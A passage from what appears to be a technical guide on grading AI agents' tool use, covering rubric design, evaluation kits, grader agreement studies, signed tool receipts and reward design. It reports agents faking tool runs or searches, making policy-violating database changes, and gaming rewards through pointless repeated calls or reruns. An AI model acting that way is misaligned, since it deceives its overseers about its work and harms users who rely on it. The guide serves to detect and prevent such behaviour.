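Some of these precautions come from *MemoReason* (2026), which describes how to create ten fictional versions of each document. The procedure includes searching Wikipedia and the web to check that the invented names don't exist, and some of the questions can't be answered from the document.

The tester should also check the scorer before using it. Kadu and colleagues run simple scripted agents through each task first, including some designed to fail. For the stock test, one script could read the record and another could copy the morning report. The tester can also score a few handwritten replies, including one that writes the count with a comma and one that gives the K8's code.

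The code and count in a reply then point to different explanations:

| What the reply contains | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The current K9 code | The agent received the record's contents during this run |
| An earlier K9 code | The agent used a stored result or notes from an earlier run |
| The K8 code | The agent queried the database but reported the wrong product |
| The correct count but no code | The agent queried the database but left out the code |
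| Neither value | The agent made no call, the call failed or the agent ignored the result |

Suppose the current code appears in 94 of the 100 runs with the tool and in none of the 300 without it. The tester can then be 95 percent confident that the code would appear in less than 1 percent of runs without the tool. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least about 94, enough to raise a 50 percent probability of a lookup to about 99 percent. If the code appeared even once without the tool, the tester should look for a leak, because 300 random guesses have about one chance in 14 million of including it.

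Removing the tool usually removes its description too, so these 300 runs can't detect a code that leaked through the description. To check for that, the tester can do another set of runs in which the tool and its description remain but every call returns an error.

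## Should a rubric score the lookup or only the answer?

Rubrics, the lists of criteria graders use to score agents, often contain a line such as "Uses the search tool." A grader with the transcript can check this line in seconds, but one who has only the answer must judge whether it sounds as if the agent searched. That kind of judgement led human annotators to accept invented weather reports.

Someone who writes this line may want any of three criteria:

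- Outcome: the answer is right.
- Evidence in the answer: the answer contains data that the grader has checked and that the agent could hardly have had without a lookup.
- Process: the transcript shows the lookup.

The table shows "Uses the search tool" rewritten in each form for the shop manager's question about whether the manufacturer has recalled a certain kettle. In this example, the manufacturer has not recalled it.

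| Criterion | Rubric line | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "The answer says that there is no recall of this model." | The correct answer |
| Evidence in the answer | "The answer gives the date and product of the newest notice on the manufacturer's site, and both match the site." | A copy of the site from the time of the run, and the full prompt |
| Process | "Before the agent answered, a tool returned the manufacturer's list of notices." | The harness's log |

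Recalls are rare, so an agent that never searches will usually meet the outcome criterion, but it will almost never name the newest notice correctly. But the manager's question has to ask for that notice, or an agent that searched and replied with a plain "no" would lose the point. Anthropic advises making everything the grader checks clear in the task description.

A rubric intended to score a search can easily end up scoring only the answer, as in an example notebook from OpenAI. Its ten questions for evaluating web search include which city has the Eiffel Tower and who first walked on the moon. The model has a search tool and an instruction to use it. A model grader then receives the question, the model's answer and the expected answer, and must "grade the quality of a web search". GPT-4.1 passed on nine questions and GPT-4.1-mini on all ten. Both models could have answered most of these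 questions from memory, so the scores provide almost no information about their searches.

A sample criterion in Google's *Evaluation Criteria*, the documentation for scoring agents built with its Agent Development Kit, has a similar problem. It requires that the final response not make up prices for products the agent "did not look up", but only the tool calls show which products the agent looked up. It would be clearer to split this into an outcome criterion, "Every price in the answer matches the price list", and a process criterion, "The agent called the price tool for every product whose price it gives".

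### The case for scoring outcomes

Agents often solve a task in a valid way that the rubric's author did not foresee. Anthropic found that tests that require specific tool calls in a set order are too rigid, and says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a fixed sequence of tools on complex tasks.

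A rule that the stock agent must call the stock tool would fail an agent that gets the same current count through a general database query, even though the query serves the shop just as well.

Outcome checks can also be too rigid. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. Its solution was better for the customer than the expected one but failed the test as written.

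Anthropic still uses some process criteria. Its sample rubric for a refund agent requires a call that verifies the customer's identity and a refund call for no more than 100. The rubric specifies only these important steps and lets the agent choose the rest.

### The case for scoring the process

An agent can give a right answer even if it skipped a check, relied on outdated memory or invented a tool result. Gritta and colleagues therefore propose adding a compliance checklist to each task, made up of yes-or-no questions about the run, such as whether the agent used a search tool to find a race calendar. A model grader reads the whole transcript and answers the questions. The score is the percentage answered "yes", and a weighted version counts risky steps more heavily.

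The test used 15 questions from the GAIA benchmark and five new ones, with 133 checklist questions in all. The table shows the results for three models, all now old.

| Model | Weighted compliance, new tasks | Correct answers, new tasks | Weighted compliance, GAIA | Correct answers, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 4 of 5 | 82.6 | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.6 | 3 of 5 | 70.2 | 5 of 15 |
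| o3-mini | 39.7 | 2 of 5 | 44.3 | 6 of 15 |

On GAIA, o3-mini answered one more question correctly than GPT-4.1-mini but followed far less of the prescribed process. In the Formula 1 task, o3-mini never looked up the race calendar, chose the wrong race and wrote as if it had run code when it hadn't. It scored 25 for compliance. GPT-4.1-mini followed nearly every step and scored 97, but then made reasoning errors and also got the answer wrong.

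GPT-4.1 got the answer right but lost 16 of 100 points because it added up the five drivers' points from memory. Gritta and colleagues say the deduction stands because the protocol required the code interpreter. A critic could reply that such a rigid rule penalizes a valid method. Such a deduction makes sense only if the required step has a purpose, and it is hard to see one when the task is to add five small numbers.

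There are so few new tasks that one answer changes a model's accuracy on them by 20 points, so the study mainly shows that the method is workable. The best model grader agreed with human annotators on 95.6 percent of the checklist questions for GAIA and 98.1 percent of those for the new tasks, but people still have to write and update the checklists.

Faults behind correct outcomes also appear in larger experiments. Rabinovich and colleagues, cited in Im's *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), found that 8 to 17 percent of the calls that changed data in tau2-bench's airline tasks violated the airline's policy, even when the database ended up in the expected state.

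### Which criterion suits which task

An outcome criterion is enough when the grader can check the whole result and does not care how the agent got it. Two examples are a bug fix that passes thorough tests and a single question about a fact that will not change.

A process criterion is necessary in three situations:

- Skipping a step can do harm even if the result is right. An agent that pays a refund without verifying the customer's identity may have paid the right person by luck.
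- The right answer is easy to guess, as with "no recall". For such questions, Flynt's GroundEval gives the transcript 70 percent of the score.
- The agent will face the question again after the facts have changed. The stock agent that copies the morning report is right only until somebody buys a kettle.

Evidence in the answer is useful when the grader has no transcript but can choose the question. The question should then ask for something hard to guess, ideally a planted value.

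A process criterion should also cover cases where the agent should not use the tool. Anthropic warns that tests that only reward searching can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. Its tests for web search in Claude included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that do not, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

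### How evaluation kits divide the work

Google's Agent Development Kit has separate criteria for final responses, tool calls and groundedness, which means support from the material the agent was given.

The tool-call criterion compares the agent's calls with a list of expected ones, such as "find_product" and then "get_stock" for the stock agent. The developer chooses one of three match types. EXACT, the default, allows no missing, extra or reordered calls. IN_ORDER allows extra calls in between, and ANY_ORDER also ignores the order.

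| Calls the agent makes | EXACT | IN_ORDER | ANY_ORDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| find_product, get_stock | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| find_product, get_warehouses, get_stock | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| get_stock, find_product | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| get_stock | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The agent in the last row may have found the product code in the employee's question and so had no need to search for it. It fails under every match type even though it queried the right record. The developer could avoid this by listing only "get_stock" and choosing ANY_ORDER. The comparison covers only the calls, not their results, so an agent whose query returned an error could still pass.

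One of the final-response criteria measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer, which is a poor way to check a number. "The shop has 1,310 blue kettles in stock" shares nearly 90 percent of its words with "The shop has 1,284 blue kettles in stock", enough to pass the threshold of 0.8 in Google's example. Another criterion has a model grader compare the meaning of the two answers, which should catch the wrong count.

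The groundedness criterion splits the response into sentences and has a model grader check each one against the context, which includes the developer's instructions and the user's message as well as the tool results. If the morning report is in the instructions, a count copied from it is supported, so an agent that made no tool call can get full marks.

Google's *Evaluation Guide* recommends using only a final-response rubric for agents with built-in search tools, because calls to these tools do not appear in the recorded sequence of tool calls. A grader therefore cannot check a rubric line such as "Uses Google Search" against that sequence, and will find no tool results there even if the agent searched. But according to Google's description of search grounding, the response comes with source addresses and grounding metadata, which a tester can save and give to the grader as a record of the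 search.

Some kits and benchmarks also check the state of the database after the run. Anthropic's sample refund rubric, for example, requires the ticket's status to be "resolved" and the refund's to be "processed". A state check can show that the agent acted, but not that it read anything, because a stock query leaves the stock table unchanged.

### Four evaluators on the same runs

Im compared several ways of scoring the same 2,160 runs on tau2-bench. In these runs, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers. Four evaluators scored every run:

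- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the required actions with the expected ones.
- A model grader, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls but has neither the expected result nor the company's policy.
- A second grader uses the same model and also has the policy.
- A simple program, the boundary evaluator, checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the log contains one.

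When the grader without the policy judged a run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2 percent of runs, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed.

To find out which evaluators were right, two people labelled 120 of the runs. They found 11 in which the agent had made a change it should not have. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation although the airline's policy did not allow it, and the conversation ended politely. They judged 55 runs correct in every respect. The table includes stronger graders, which Im tried only on the labelled runs. All the model graders in the table had the full transcript.

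| Evaluator | Forbidden changes it passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs it failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also rejected most of the correct runs. In this sample, it was only about 1.4 times as likely to reject a run with a forbidden change as a fully correct one, while the boundary evaluator was about 28 times as likely.

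These graders had the evidence and still missed it, so giving a grader the transcript is not enough. Mohammadi's judge did far better with a transcript, perhaps because it had to check the steps one by one, while Im's graders gave a verdict on the whole conversation. Gritta and colleagues also got good results with narrow, factual questions. But the experiments used different models and faults, so other explanations are possible.

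The boundary evaluator caught only 24 of the 53 runs in which the annotators disagreed with the agent's decision about changing the database. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made an expected change but got its content or timing wrong. The human labels are open to question, because Im was one of the two annotators and the other worked for the same organization.

A rubric can score the lookup with a program that checks whether the question requires a stock query and whether the log contains a successful one. The program doesn't need to read the agent's prose.

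Another option is to let the grader investigate. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave model graders search tools or access to a restored copy of the files, database or desktop that the agent had worked on. Across 155 tasks and 516 runs, this raised the graders' average F1 score (which penalizes both missed successes and false ones, with 1 as a perfect score) by 0.13, to 0.72. A grader with this access can check a stock count, but it still needs the log to check whether the agent looked the count up.

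### What counts as proof of process

The best proof that an agent called a tool is a record that the harness wrote when it executed the call. Text written by the model is not proof, even if it appears in the transcript. Examples of such text are the o3-mini agent's pretended code run and the unexecuted tool requests in Gurram's experiment.

A state change also proves that the agent used the tool if only the tool could have caused it. For example, if there is a new reservation after the run and nobody else had access to the system, the agent must have created it.

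A grader who reads a shortened log can wrongly conclude that evidence is missing. Im also tested a safeguard in which a model reviewed each proposed database change before the agent could make it. The reviewing model saw only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail run, it rejected a legitimate order change five times, repeatedly objecting that nothing confirmed the order's "pending" status. The status was in the tool's result, at character 950.

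Signed receipts can protect a record from later tampering. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes how they work:

1. The model requests a tool call, and the harness executes it.
2. The harness writes a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, the time, and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the input and of the output.
3. It computes a signature from these fields and a secret key that the model never sees. The method, called HMAC, makes it practically impossible to produce a valid signature without the key.
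4. The model receives the result and the receipt's identifier, and cites the identifier in its answer.
5. A program finds the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the answer with the recorded result.

If the agent cites a call that never happened, the program finds no valid receipt. A receipt also stores a result count and some extracted facts, but in Basu's layout the signature does not directly cover them. A careful checker would confirm that the original output matches the signed hash, then recompute the count and facts from that output.

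Basu tested the system on 1,200 responses with inserted errors and 600 clean ones, in four languages. It detected 94.2 percent of the invented tool calls, 87.6 percent of the wrong counts and 91.3 percent of the false claims that a search had found nothing. Overall, it detected 91 percent of the errors and raised a false alarm on 4 percent of the clean responses. If one response in twenty contained an error, about 54 percent of the system's alarms would be correct. Errors that models make on their own may be harder to detect than inserted ones.

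A valid receipt proves only that the harness ran a call and received a certain output, not that the call was the right one, that the tool's data were correct or that the result shaped the answer. The checker should also compare the receipt's timestamp with the time of the run, or an agent could cite an old receipt. Anyone who can verify an HMAC signature has the key and could forge one, so an outside auditor has to trust the operator or ask for a public-key signature, which the auditor can verify without being able to create it.

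The agent's own account, including any status line it fills in itself, is part of the answer and doesn't prove what the agent did. Basu's system also asks the model to label each claim as a tool result or an inference, but Basu acknowledges that a dishonest model could label everything as a tool result. The agent's account can still be useful as a list of claims to check against the log.

### Verdicts for a missing transcript

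Without a transcript, a grader who must answer yes or no to "Did the agent look this up?" will often have to guess. A four-verdict scale avoids this.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Lookup shown | A checked detail matches the record, and the grader has good reason to exclude memory, the prompt and a lucky guess. |
| Consistent with a lookup | A checked detail matches the record, but the agent could have got it another way. |
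| Not shown | The answer contains no checked detail that favours a lookup. |
| Contradicted | The answer claims a tool result that the source could not have returned at the time. |

The Forensic Science Regulator warns about the phrase "consistent with", so a grader who uses that verdict should always name the other explanation, for example "consistent with a lookup, but also with copying the morning report".

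Suppose an employee asks at 10:30 how many blue kettles remain. The morning report in the agent's prompt gives 1,284. The database's history shows the count has been 1,251 since 10:22, when order 7730524 reduced it by six. The table shows how three replies score on the scale.

| Reply | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "There are 1,251 left. The latest order, 7730524, took six at 10:22." | Lookup shown | The count and the order match the database, and neither is in the prompt. |
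| "We have plenty of blue kettles." | Not shown | The reply is true, but the report alone would support it. |
| "I just checked the live database, and there are 1,284." | Contradicted | The database no longer held 1,284. |

If nobody had bought a kettle since 8:00, the third reply would match both the database and the report, and the verdict would be "consistent with a lookup". So the same reply can get different verdicts depending on the record.

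The verdict "contradicted" applies to the agent's claim to have checked and does not prove that it made no call. The agent may have queried the database and then copied the old figure. If it had replied only "1,284", without claiming to have checked, the verdict would be "not shown", although the outdated number would still be evidence against a lookup.

For a process criterion, the grader should give the point for "lookup shown", withhold it for "contradicted" and leave the criterion unscored for the other two. Anthropic similarly recommends letting model graders answer "Unknown" when they lack information. If many answers remain unscored, the tester needs the transcripts or better questions.

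### What agents learn from these scores

Developers also use rubrics as rewards in training. If the reward depends on signs of tool use, an agent may learn to produce those signs without benefiting from the tools. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this tool-call hacking.

In an extreme case, *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to use chemistry tools and rewarded it for making the expected calls, with no penalty for extra ones. The model made 98 percent of the expected calls, but it averaged 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed. About half were repeats, and in 97 percent of runs it used up its allowance of calls without giving an answer. When the reward also accounted for unnecessary calls, the model stayed within 0.1 of the necessary number and always finished.

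OpenAI saw a subtler version in a released model, GPT-5.1, which had learned to use the browser as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched. OpenAI traced this habit to a training bug that had rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The habit accounted for most of the model's deceptive behavior in actual use.

A model grader that judges the process can also be fooled. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that earns a reward for repeatedly fixing and retesting its work. The agent could run the same test command several times without fixing anything, and the grader might accept it. *Lean4AgenticRL* adds a program that looks for such repetition and can only subtract points, so the agent cannot earn anything by satisfying it.

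*MUA-RL* (2025) gives its agent a reward of 1 if it completes the task in accordance with its instructions and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for making a tool call or formatting it correctly. This works only if the task cannot be completed without the tool. If the count in the morning report is still correct, an agent that copies it would also get the full reward, and training would reinforce the copying. To prevent this, the developer can change the stock after the report, so that only an agent that queries the database gets the right count.

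These experiments rewarded tool calls or completed tasks. A reward based only on the answer's wording would be easier to exploit, because the agent could earn it without calling a tool.
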